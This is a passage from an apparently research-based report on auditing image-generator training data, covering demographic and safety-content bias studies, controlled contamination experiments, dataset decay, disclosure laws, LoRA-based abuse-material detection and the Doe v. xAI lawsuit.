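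Real-world statistics avoid this problem but require a choice of population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares generated images with public demographic data for places, occupations and surnames. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that one intersectional group made up 1.3% of generated faces, against 5.27% expected from the population, a shortage that can't be seen in separate totals for gender and race. LAION-5B has captions in more than 100 languages, so it is hard to judge by American figures. A White share of 50–60% would be roughly right for the United States but far too high for the world.

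Population figures can also introduce the bias that an auditor is looking for. More than nine in ten of the world's prisoners are men, so a skew of +57% towards men might look unremarkable when compared with prison statistics. Using prison statistics to judge racial skew would build any prejudice of police and courts into the baseline.

A third possible baseline is the web itself. An auditor can compare a collection with the pages it came from, as Hong and her co-authors did with CommonPool, to find out what the curators' filters changed. This is the fairest test of the curators, but it leaves out any bias that was already on the web. Relative change is even more lenient because it compares a collection only with itself. If LAION-400M contained just a thousand pictures of Southeast Asian people, and crime words were as common in their captions as in everyone else's, the relative change would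 be zero.

Smith and colleagues want researchers to state both a target and how much deviation from it is acceptable. The audit of LAION-400M reports skews of +13% for South Asian people and +206% for Middle Eastern people but does not specify where between these figures a skew becomes unacceptable.

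## Whether the contents of the data predict what a generator makes

In LAION-400M, pictures labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as likely as the average picture with a race label to have a crime word in the caption. That skew would be much more worrying if it led a generator to answer the prompt "a criminal" with pictures of Middle Eastern men. Most audits of training data rest on an argument of this kind:

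1. The collection contains some harmful content, such as pornography or a skewed association.
2. A developer trained a generator on the part of the collection that contains it.
3. Training on that content made the generator produce more harmful pictures.
4. Removing the content would therefore make the generator produce fewer of them.

Counting content in a collection shows only that the collection contains it. A generator trained on that content only if the developer used the part of the collection that includes it. Stable Diffusion first trained on the English part of LAION-5B, and several later versions trained on images selected for their aesthetic scores. A developer can also drop every image with a high NSFW score before training. A particular model may therefore never have trained on some of the pornography in LAION-5B.

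The best way to test whether particular content in the training data caused a change in a generator's pictures is to train the same model with and without that content. Even if the content had an effect, removing it might achieve little, because a generator may be able to make the same picture from other things it has learned.

### Leaving whole classes out

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of this test as a baseline for a new training method. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 contest classes into 131 canine classes (dogs and their relatives) and 869 others, such as garbage trucks, which stood in for unsafe content. They trained two kinds of generator, each once on all the classes and once on the canine classes alone. Then they prompted the generators for the other 869 classes and used a classifier to check whether the pictures matched the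 prompts.

The generators trained on everything succeeded 67% and 56% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% for those trained only on canines. Removing a class from the training data therefore left the generators almost unable to depict it.

The canine-only models also made less varied pictures of canines. A standard diversity score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for one kind of generator and from 0.71 to 0.56 for the other. Sundara Rajan and colleagues suggest that a model also learns about lighting, composition and the like from pictures of unwanted things. But the canine-only training set was about an eighth as large, which could explain some of the drop.

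Filtering ImageNet is a much easier case than filtering a web collection. ImageNet's labels let the researchers remove nearly every picture of a garbage truck, and the model could not assemble one from the remaining pictures of dogs. If a developer removes nudity from LAION-5B, the collection still has millions of pictures of people, skin and beaches, from which a model might assemble a nude image.

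### Predicting gender from the captions

Outside such experiments, the best evidence of a link between data and output is about gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to predict the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. They collected 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

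They then used prompts like "A picture of a sailor" to generate 100 pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and another 100 with version 1.4, for a total of 742,000. They kept the pictures that showed exactly one person whom a vision-language model labelled male or female. If fewer than 100 remained for a word, they generated more, up to a limit of 500.

They fitted a straight line to predict the share of women in the generated pictures from their share in the training images, using only words that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. The line explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. They also measured gender associations in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Summarising all the results, they say that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

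The 60–70% figure, called R², measures only how well the line predicts the differences between words, not how much of the bias came from the data. If a generator showed 20 percentage points fewer women than the training data for every word, the line would fit perfectly and R² would be 100%, even though the generator had added a large bias.

The unexplained third may not come from the model either. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more, but Girrbach and colleagues point out that bias can also spread indirectly, between words that often occur together. They also measured bias in LAION-400M, while the two generators were trained on parts of LAION-5B. The researchers expected the two datasets to have similar content.

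A good prediction also doesn't establish a cause. Stable Diffusion 1 converts each prompt into numbers using the part of CLIP that processes text, its text encoder, and CLIP was trained on OpenAI's own unreleased data. If "sailor" usually accompanies pictures of men in both CLIP's training data and the generator's, an auditor can't tell which dataset led the generator to show men. There is evidence of CLIP's influence. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that Stable Diffusion models with CLIP as their text encoder learn biases in how people judge others from their faces.

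Girrbach and colleagues got inconclusive results for race, because too few of the words occurred often enough with pictures of people who weren't white. They could not show that the racial skews in captions with crime words carry over to a generator.

### The amplification paradox

A generator can also appear to exaggerate the bias in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with 62 occupations. For each one, they took 500 random training images whose captions named the occupation. They also generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets, and measured amplification as:

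$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Here *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training images. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated pictures, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, but much of this came from a difference between captions and prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so 68% of the captions for female mechanics included it, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts never mention gender, so they resemble the captions that leave it out, and the images with those captions are more skewed than the rest. For engineers, about 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender showed women, compared with about 10% of the others.

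A word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. Training images captioned with "president" included the heads of sports teams and business associations, while the prompts mostly produced images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using training captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
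|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| The 500 captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions specify the person's gender, and the generated images nearly always match. For captions that don't specify gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues regard this test as a lower bound, since ordinary users don't write prompts that match training captions. They also left out occupations that skewed male in the data and female in the output, or the reverse, so their averages cover only occupations where the bias ran in the same direction in both.

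Whatever the reason for the amplification, it still affects users: someone who types "engineer" gets a smaller share of women than the training images of engineers contain. But the study changes how an auditor should count. Counting all the engineers in LAION would have predicted the generated pictures poorly, while counting only those whose captions have no gender words would have come much closer.

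Even that count can't predict a generator's output exactly, because the output also depends on the generator's settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of noise-removal steps. As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. In smaller models, they also changed how strongly the generator follows the prompt. The output was less biased than the training data at a low setting and more biased at a high one, so whether a model "amplifies" its data may depend on the settings used.

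### Larger collections and CLIP

Birhane and colleagues found a higher rate of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M, which raised the question of whether models trained on LAION-2B-en were worse. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 models trained on the two collections, though these were CLIP-type models rather than generators.

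The researchers showed each model 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. The model matched each portrait to the best fit among eight descriptions, which included "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. The table gives the share of men that two of the model designs labelled "criminal".

| | Smaller design, LAION-400M | Smaller design, LAION-2B-en | Larger design, LAION-400M | Larger design, LAION-2B-en |
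|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

Switching from the smaller collection to the larger one made the "criminal" label much more common in the larger design and much less common in the smaller design. An auditor who knew only what was in the two collections could not have predicted these opposite changes. The gap between Black and White men changed a little more consistently. It grew from 4 to 16 percentage points in the larger design and from 10 to 46 in the smaller one, but narrowed slightly in a third.

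An earlier comparison, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), covered only the larger design. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) publicised it and quoted Birhane as saying that scale "only degrades the datasets further, amplifying bias". The later results for smaller models don't support such a general claim about models.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. LAION-2B-en is larger, but LAION also filtered it less strictly, and Birhane and colleagues say that differences in training probably influenced the results. Hateful captions were only 0.046 percentage points more common in the larger collection, which seems too little to explain a rise of 65 points. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a different choice of descriptions could reverse the findings. Seven of the eight descriptions were insulting, which left only one harmless option when a model could not classify a portrait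 confidently.

These results matter only indirectly, and only for generators that use a CLIP-type model to process prompts. A tendency to match Black men's faces with the word "criminal" could affect the images such a generator produces when a prompt contains that word, but Birhane and colleagues didn't test this.

### Training on more and fewer unsafe images

The history of commercial generators seems to support filtering sexual and violent content out of training data. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare two models from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, and Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of real individuals. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on weakly filtered data from LAION-5B, and versions of it became effective tools for making such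 images.

But OpenAI also kept its model on its own servers, blocked some prompts and checked the results, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion and turn off its filter. Users also trained Stable Diffusion further on their own data. A technique called DreamBooth let them add a person's appearance from three to five photographs, and some users trained the model on pornography. The comparison can't separate the effect of LAION-5B from the effects of these other differences.

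Felix Friedrich and colleagues ran the controlled experiment for *No Safe Dose*. Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. The team started with 7.94 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, the detector that applies a written policy, rated 96,000 of them unsafe. They built seven training sets with different numbers of unsafe images and trained the same model on each with the same settings.

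The researchers added duplicates of the unsafe images to the full-size sets to raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. They then gave every model the same 10,000 prompts. One thousand were harmless, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, intended to produce unsafe pictures in one of nine categories.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
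|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe pictures, although the increase levelled off above 5%. Because the researchers kept everything else the same, this is good evidence that the unsafe training images caused the increase. Three other detectors gave different totals but also rated the model trained without unsafe images as the safest.

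Each figure in the table comes from one training run, and results vary between runs. The team therefore trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each, with different random starting points. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, a gap about as large as the one in the table. Every 0% model had a lower average than every 1.2% model, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Friedrich and colleagues filtered out about one image in 80 and found no measurable loss in picture quality. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did find a loss, but they had removed most of ImageNet.

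### Share and number

The same 96,000 unsafe images had a much larger effect in a set of 1 million than in a set of 8 million. Sets of 1 million and 8 million with the same share of unsafe images gave similar results. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the share of unsafe images rather than their number, at least for a fixed amount of training. The set of 100,000 was an exception, which they attribute to its lack of variety.

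Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images per step, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. Whatever the size of the set, about 310,000 of these were unsafe at a share of 1.2%, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. Because the amount of training was fixed, the share determined how often a model was shown unsafe images, and it may have mattered only for that reason.

To check this, the team trained one model for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the number of times it was trained on unsafe images, but the share of its generated pictures that were unsafe rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share of unsafe images in the training set to 1.2% instead raised that rate by 1.6 points. This supports their conclusion, though the check relied on a single training run.

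They also fitted a curve to the seven results, where *p* is the unsafe percentage of the training images and *q* the unsafe percentage of the generated pictures:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

According to this curve, *q* can't go much above 27% however many unsafe images a developer adds. Half of the possible increase has already happened at 1.2%, the unsafe share of the original collection. But the seven training sets had only four different unsafe shares, and the curve has four adjustable numbers, so its close fit is only weak evidence that the shape is right.

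The finding about shares doesn't justify dismissing rare content. Confirmed links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example, made up only 0.000017% of LAION-5B. For that share, the curve predicts an increase of far less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but the lowest nonzero share the team tested was about 35,000 times higher. The curve also describes unsafe pictures in general, so it can't show whether a model can learn one specific thing from a few very similar images.

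### Ordinary prompts

Training on unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe pictures only with adversarial prompts, from 18.3% for the model trained without unsafe images to 29.2% for the one trained with the most. With harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is invisible to ordinary users.

With only 1,000 harmless prompts, the experiment can't detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which would be a million pictures for a service that handles a billion prompts. The captions are a bigger problem. Models had written or rewritten captions for much of the training data, so an unsafe picture probably had an accurate caption. On the web, pornography may have captions containing words that people also use in innocent prompts, as the captions with "Latina" and "nun" in LAION-400M suggest. A generator trained on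 such pairs might produce sexual pictures for ordinary users, and this experiment can't rule that out.

Friedrich and colleagues also call the result for the original collection a 17-fold amplification, since 1.2% of the training images and 20.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. This comparison makes the mistake that Seshadri and colleagues warn about, because nine in ten of the prompts asked for unsafe content, while very few of the training captions can have described any. Even a model trained on no unsafe images produced 16.6% unsafe pictures, and the unsafe training images added 4.1 points to that.

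### Which kinds of content carry over

The effect differed by category. The table gives the share of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard put in each category, along with the category's share of the 96,000 unsafe training images.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Generated pictures, 0% model | Generated pictures, 9.6% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 7.11% |
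| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.88% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.60% |

Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of unsafe training images but had a small effect on what the models generated. Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share of the training data most closely. Friedrich and colleagues found no significant relationship for hate and self-harm. They suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on context.

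The evidence on hate is weaker than this suggests. Generated hateful pictures became about twice as common between the 0% and 9.6% models, much like nude ones, but they were so rare that the absolute change was small. They became slightly less common at 1.2%, where the training set held only about 3,000 hateful images. Detectors are also worse at recognising hateful images than sexual ones. The result is better read as showing no clear effect than as evidence that hateful training images are harmless.

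### The unsafe pictures that filtering didn't prevent

After the team removed every image that LlavaGuard flagged, 16.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, so the team removed every image that any of four detectors flagged, about 15% of the remaining set, and trained the model again. The share of unsafe pictures fell only to 13.6%.

False alarms may account for some of the rest. The four detectors rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the 0% model's pictures as unsafe, so the figure depends heavily on the detector, though no detector's rate was close to zero.

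The text encoder also affects the output. Replacing the original with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Like Stable Diffusion, the team's generator used a text encoder that others had trained on different data, so an audit of the image collection covers only part of what influenced the output.

Friedrich and colleagues think the main remaining cause is that the generator combines harmless things into harmful pictures. For instance, it could learn about knives from pictures of kitchens and about frightened faces from film stills. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why their results differ so much from those of Sundara Rajan and colleagues, whose models had seen only canines and so had learned nothing they could combine into a garbage truck.

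The team also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, after removing everything that LlavaGuard flagged. This model made unsafe pictures 23.1% of the time, more often than the model trained on a set of generated images that was 1.2% unsafe. An auditor therefore can't assume that a generator will make unsafe pictures less often because its training collection has a smaller share of them.

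This was also the only model in the study whose main training used real photographs. All the sets with unsafe images consisted of pictures made by FLUX, Midjourney and similar generators, so the experiment did not measure how steeply the rate would rise with unsafe photographs. All the models belong to one family. The largest had 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave nearly the same results as the standard 1.2-billion-parameter version.

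### Tuning after the main training

Developers usually tune a generator on a small set of attractive pictures after its main training. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that none of the four detectors flagged. Every model became less safe. The rate for the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost as high as the most contaminated model's rate before tuning. The most contaminated model rose from 26.4% to 32.2%, so filtering the original data still helped, but less than before tuning.

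A clean audit is weak evidence that a generator is safe. In this case, an audit of the tuning images would have found nothing wrong, yet training on them had a larger effect than the 96,000 unsafe images in the original collection. The researchers suggest that tuning made the generator more capable and its pictures more realistic, which also made it better at producing the images that the adversarial prompts were written to elicit.

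### What an auditor may infer

The evidence is strongest for nudity and sexual content. If an auditor finds a lot of it in data that a developer used, the auditor can reasonably expect the generator to produce it more readily when asked. Filtering should help but may not solve the problem. The same is probably true of violence. For weapons, the amount in the data is a poor guide to what the generator will produce.

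A count of hateful content in the training data does little or nothing to help predict the pictures a generator makes. The Hate Content Rate is even less directly related to those pictures, because it measures captions, and Friedrich and colleagues varied only images.

For gender, an auditor can predict fairly well which occupations a generator will show as mostly male or mostly female by counting images whose captions resemble real prompts, but can't predict the exact shares. It is too early to say how much balancing the data would help, since neither Girrbach and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues trained a generator on balanced data. For race, a large skew in the captions is a good reason to test the generator, but it can't replace the test.

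There is no controlled evidence for CSAM, and it will be hard to get. Friedrich and colleagues write that they could not legally have trained or tested a model on illegal content. If generators do combine what they learn from separate pictures, a model trained on images of clothed children and naked adults might produce CSAM without having seen any examples, so deleting every abuse image from the training data might not be enough to prevent it.

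A generator may also reproduce private images from its training data. Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diffusion models memorised and reproduced individual training images. The share of private images in the data can't predict this, because even one copy matters to the person in the picture.

The case for removing illegal and private images doesn't depend on predicting what a generator will make. Each new copy of an abuse image harms the child in it, even if nobody ever trains a model. Someone whose passport is in CommonPool has a complaint about the people who collected and shared it, and a developer can't answer that complaint by showing that the generator never produces images of passports.

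## Auditing data that is closed or has disappeared

Researchers often audit LAION-5B and CommonPool, largely because their makers published them. Most developers of commercial generators publish much less, so how much an auditor can excavate depends on which of three kinds of access they have.

An auditor with full access has the images, their captions and some record of where the images came from, and can read captions, count websites, rerun filters and look at pictures to check the counts.

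An auditor who has only a description of the data must rely on what the developer chose or was obliged to write. The auditor can still criticise the stated choices, such as training on users' own pictures, but can't compare the pictures with their captions or check that the description is true.

An auditor who has only the finished model can prompt it. If the developer has released the weights (the numbers that training adjusted), the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings. But a model contains no captions or curation decisions to read, so any conclusion about the data is an inference.

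### Link rot

Full access can decay through link rot, the gradual disappearance of the web images to which LAION's and DataComp's addresses point.

| Collection | Released | Downloaded or checked | Images missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | September 2022 | 9.3% |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | Late 2023 | About 30% of the addresses Thiel's team checked |
| CommonPool (smallest version) | 2023 | April 2025 | 21.4% |
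| Re-LAION-5B | 2024, with addresses from 2022 or earlier | For a 2026 study | About 54%, including images that had changed |

The rows don't give a rate of decay, because the samples differ. Thiel's team, for example, chose suspicious images instead of random ones.

The first row comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, whose makers recovered 375,689,394 pairs and considered that enough for general conclusions. For the overall share of men and women it almost certainly is. For rare content the answer depends on whether the missing images resemble the rest:

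share found = original share × survival rate of the category ÷ survival rate of the whole collection

Suppose 1% of a collection was pornographic when a developer downloaded it. Since then, half of the pornographic images and a quarter of the others have disappeared, so about 75% of the collection survives. An auditor would now find that 0.67% of the surviving images are pornographic (0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75), and would underestimate the share in the model's training data by a third. If both kinds had disappeared at the same rate, the share would still be 1%.

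An auditor can't classify missing pictures, so they can't measure the category's survival rate directly. But LAION's table still has the caption, CLIP score and safety score for each dead link. If dead links have much higher safety scores than live ones, the auditor can tell whether the count is too high or too low.

The developer's own copy may still include the missing images. Thiel told Hendrix that a model may have learned from abuse images that are no longer online and that no outsider can check. Someone who downloads Re-LAION-5B today also gets a collection that doesn't exactly match what any 2022 generator trained on, because LAION removed tens of millions of links in 2024.

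### The penalty for openness

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. LAION then withdrew the dataset because of Thiel's findings, and other researchers had no official copy in which to check or extend them until Re-LAION-5B came out eight months later.

In late December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed a model trained on LAION-5B, although he thought the models did most of the harm. He had expected people to see the problem as specific to open models, but he suspected that generators trained on secret data had it too, to varying degrees. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that publishing training data only causes trouble.

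LAION was still right to withdraw a list containing links to abuse images. Publishing a collection lets people inspect it but also lets them copy it.

The case for releasing a dataset publicly is that outsiders ask questions its makers wouldn't and can repeat each other's counts. LAION, for example, probably wouldn't have commissioned a study of its captions labelled as Luxembourgish. But public release puts the people in the pictures at risk, since everyone who downloads CommonPool may get their passports and résumés, and nobody can recall the copies.

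Under vetted access, an institution keeps the data and lets approved researchers study it under conditions, without copying it. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Evaluation without Generation* to test a method for detecting models specialised for producing CSAM. Organisations with legal authority kept the models throughout. For security, the researchers don't disclose where the models came from or how they were verified, so readers have to take the test set on trust. Vetting also lets the institution turn away critics.

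A developer that audits its own data can examine every image, including those that have vanished from the web, and can act before anyone uses the model. By 2022 Google had trained Imagen on LAION-400M and its own private data. An audit of LAION-400M found pornographic pictures, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google decided not to release Imagen to the public at that time. Few outside audits have stopped a generator's release. Birhane and colleagues had reported the same kinds of content in LAION-400M in 2021. Outsiders could confirm the findings only because that dataset was public, and nobody outside Google could check the private data.

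A self-audit is therefore most useful for preventing harm and least useful for settling a dispute about the developer's conduct. For settling a dispute, vetted access seems the best of the three, as long as the developer doesn't choose the auditors.

### What developers must now disclose

The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that require descriptions of training data. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Office could enforce this only from 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

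The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a six-page template for developers to fill in and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". One section identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data. Another lists sources, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. For scraped data, developers list the largest web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. The last section covers how the developer respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

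| Excavator's question | EU summary | LAION-5B's table |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of source? | Yes | Yes |
| Which websites? | The largest | The address of every image file |
| What caption came with a picture? | No | Yes |
| How did the filters score a picture? | No | Yes, if it passed |
| Is a particular picture included? | No | Often, by searching for its address or caption |

Compliance started slowly. After an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, although many major developers had released updated models by then.

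Some makers of image generators published their training-content summaries just as enforcement began. Black Forest Labs (2026) dated its FLUX 3 summary 1 August, about two weeks after the model's release. Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 2 August, covers FIBO, FIBO Lite and FIBO Edit.

Two of the researchers who counted the summaries work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which now grades the summaries. In the lab's *FLUX.3* (2026), the summary's general information section scores about 71 for completeness, only 37 for clarity, and 100 for correctness. The graders work from the document, so a high mark for correctness can't confirm what was in the training data.

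California's law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, challenged the law in federal court, and in 2026 a judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

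Such statements can be very general. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole FLUX family. It lists data bought privately from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, usage data, synthetic data and data the company generated itself. An auditor can learn from this list that customers' use of the product feeds back into training, which matters for consent.

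But the list doesn't name any dataset, supplier or website. It doesn't mention scraped web pages either, but it begins with "including", so the company may still have used them. The company gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens", so a reader can't work out how many images there were. For an earlier model, FLUX.2, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no released data and therefore no datasheet.

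The summaries alone don't let anyone examine a dataset's cut-offs the way Buschek and Thorp examined LAION's. They are more useful for deciding whom to question. A photographer who finds a stock agency's domain in a summary can ask both the agency and the developer about it.

### Inferring the data from the pictures

When the training data is unavailable, auditors usually prompt the generator and look at the results instead. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had audited AI systems and found that they most often reviewed about ten images at once. One had generated about 300 images, roughly 30 for each of ten occupations. Ten images are few enough to miss a common problem. If a quarter of a generator's pictures for a prompt have the problem, a set of ten will not show it about one time in 18.

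Huang and colleagues built a tool that charts what appears in generated images and suggests further prompts and criteria. In a test with 24 people, these aids led participants to examine more prompts and images. Auditors can learn more about the generator this way, but what they learn is still weak evidence about its training data.

A lawsuit against xAI takes that step. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the complaint alleges that xAI didn't use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, and argues that Grok couldn't have produced sexualised pictures of real people if xAI had. The allegation may be true, but that argument for it is unsound. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering the training images didn't stop the generator from making unsafe pictures, and Grok can also start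 from a photograph that a user uploads.

A recovered training image is much stronger evidence. Generators sometimes memorise a picture and reproduce it almost exactly, especially if the training set had many copies. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption and recovered about a hundred near-copies. If a text prompt alone reproduces a distinctive photograph in detail, the developer almost certainly trained on a copy of it, though not necessarily one taken from the website where its owner posted it.

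Failing to recover an image from a generator is almost no evidence that the image was absent from the training data, since the attempt failed for over 99.9% of images known to be in the data. The researchers also needed the published captions to write their prompts. With a secret collection, only someone who already has the picture can recognise it. The test cannot be used for CSAM, because trying to generate such images is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

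### Testing a model without generating anything

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed their method to get around that prohibition. It tests add-ons called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which people use to specialise a generator for a style, a person or a type of content. A LoRA keeps a layer's original weights *W* unchanged and adds an update, Δ*W* = *BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* are so thin that the file is often only a few megabytes, which makes it easy to share.

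The method, Gaussian probing, works like this:

1. Attach the LoRA to the generator and feed in random noise, with no prompt.
2. Run the noise-removal steps and record the activity in chosen inner layers, without ever turning the result into a picture.
3. Average the recordings over the steps and over many samples of noise, which gives a list of numbers describing the LoRA's effect.
4. Use a classifier, trained on such lists from LoRAs of known type, to decide whether the new one resembles those specialised for harmless pictures, adult pornography or CSAM.

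It correctly identified every CSAM LoRA in the test: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1. Because these samples are small, the long-run miss rate could still be about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 4% for FLUX.1. It also wrongly flagged 4.21% of the harmless FLUX.1 LoRAs. At that rate, a platform that receives 100,000 harmless uploads would get more than 4,000 false alarms, so people would have to investigate the flags by some other means.

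In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) classify LoRAs from their weights, without running the generator. For each layer, they calculate the direction in which the LoRA changes the output most strongly (the leading left singular vector of Δ*W*). They tested the method only on harmless stand-ins, including 300 LoRAs trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. Their classifier distinguished the age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

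One of their experiments comes close to inferring the make-up of a dataset from a model trained on it. They trained 270 more LoRAs on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the pictures showed children. The classifier had not been trained on LoRAs made from mixtures, but its confidence in the label "child" rose with the proportion of children in the training pictures, passing the halfway point at about 55%.

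This evidence concerns the data someone used to make an add-on, not the billions of images used to train the original generator. Both methods measure changes from a known starting model, and both need many labelled examples. A pretrained generator has no such starting point, and few generators have training data that an auditor could use as labels. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave pretrained models to future work. Even a reliable test of what a pretrained generator can do might not identify its training data, because generators can combine separate things they have learned.

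### Doe v. xAI

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI (renamed SpaceXAI in July, according to Michigan Public, 2026) in federal court in San Jose. According to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026), she alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and then used pictures Grok had generated as further training material. The court has not established either claim.

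According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026), images of Doe have circulated online since at least the early 2000s, and investigators know their hashes well. The complaint says that Grok has generated pictures of her. It also says that Grok probably ingested any CSAM posted over the past year on X, the social network into which xAI built Grok, because X treats anything posted there as training material under Grok's terms of service. xAI didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

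None of this proves what was in the training data. The terms of service show what xAI allows itself to use, but it could have filtered the posts before training. A generated picture of Doe could have come from an old photograph that a user uploaded. The known hashes identify her images as CSAM and make it possible to search for them, but they don't show that the images were in xAI's collection. Ars Technica noted that the complaint gives little detail on the training claim, and that nothing indicates xAI used the LAION dataset in which researchers had found abuse images.

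If xAI had trained only on LAION-5B, an authorised organisation could compare the hashes of Doe's images with those in the published metadata. For Grok, only xAI or someone it gives access to the data can make that comparison. In an EU summary, xAI would disclose whether it trained on users' posts and how it tried to remove illegal content, but not whether the removal worked. The secrecy also makes it hard for xAI to clear itself, because outsiders couldn't check a denial.

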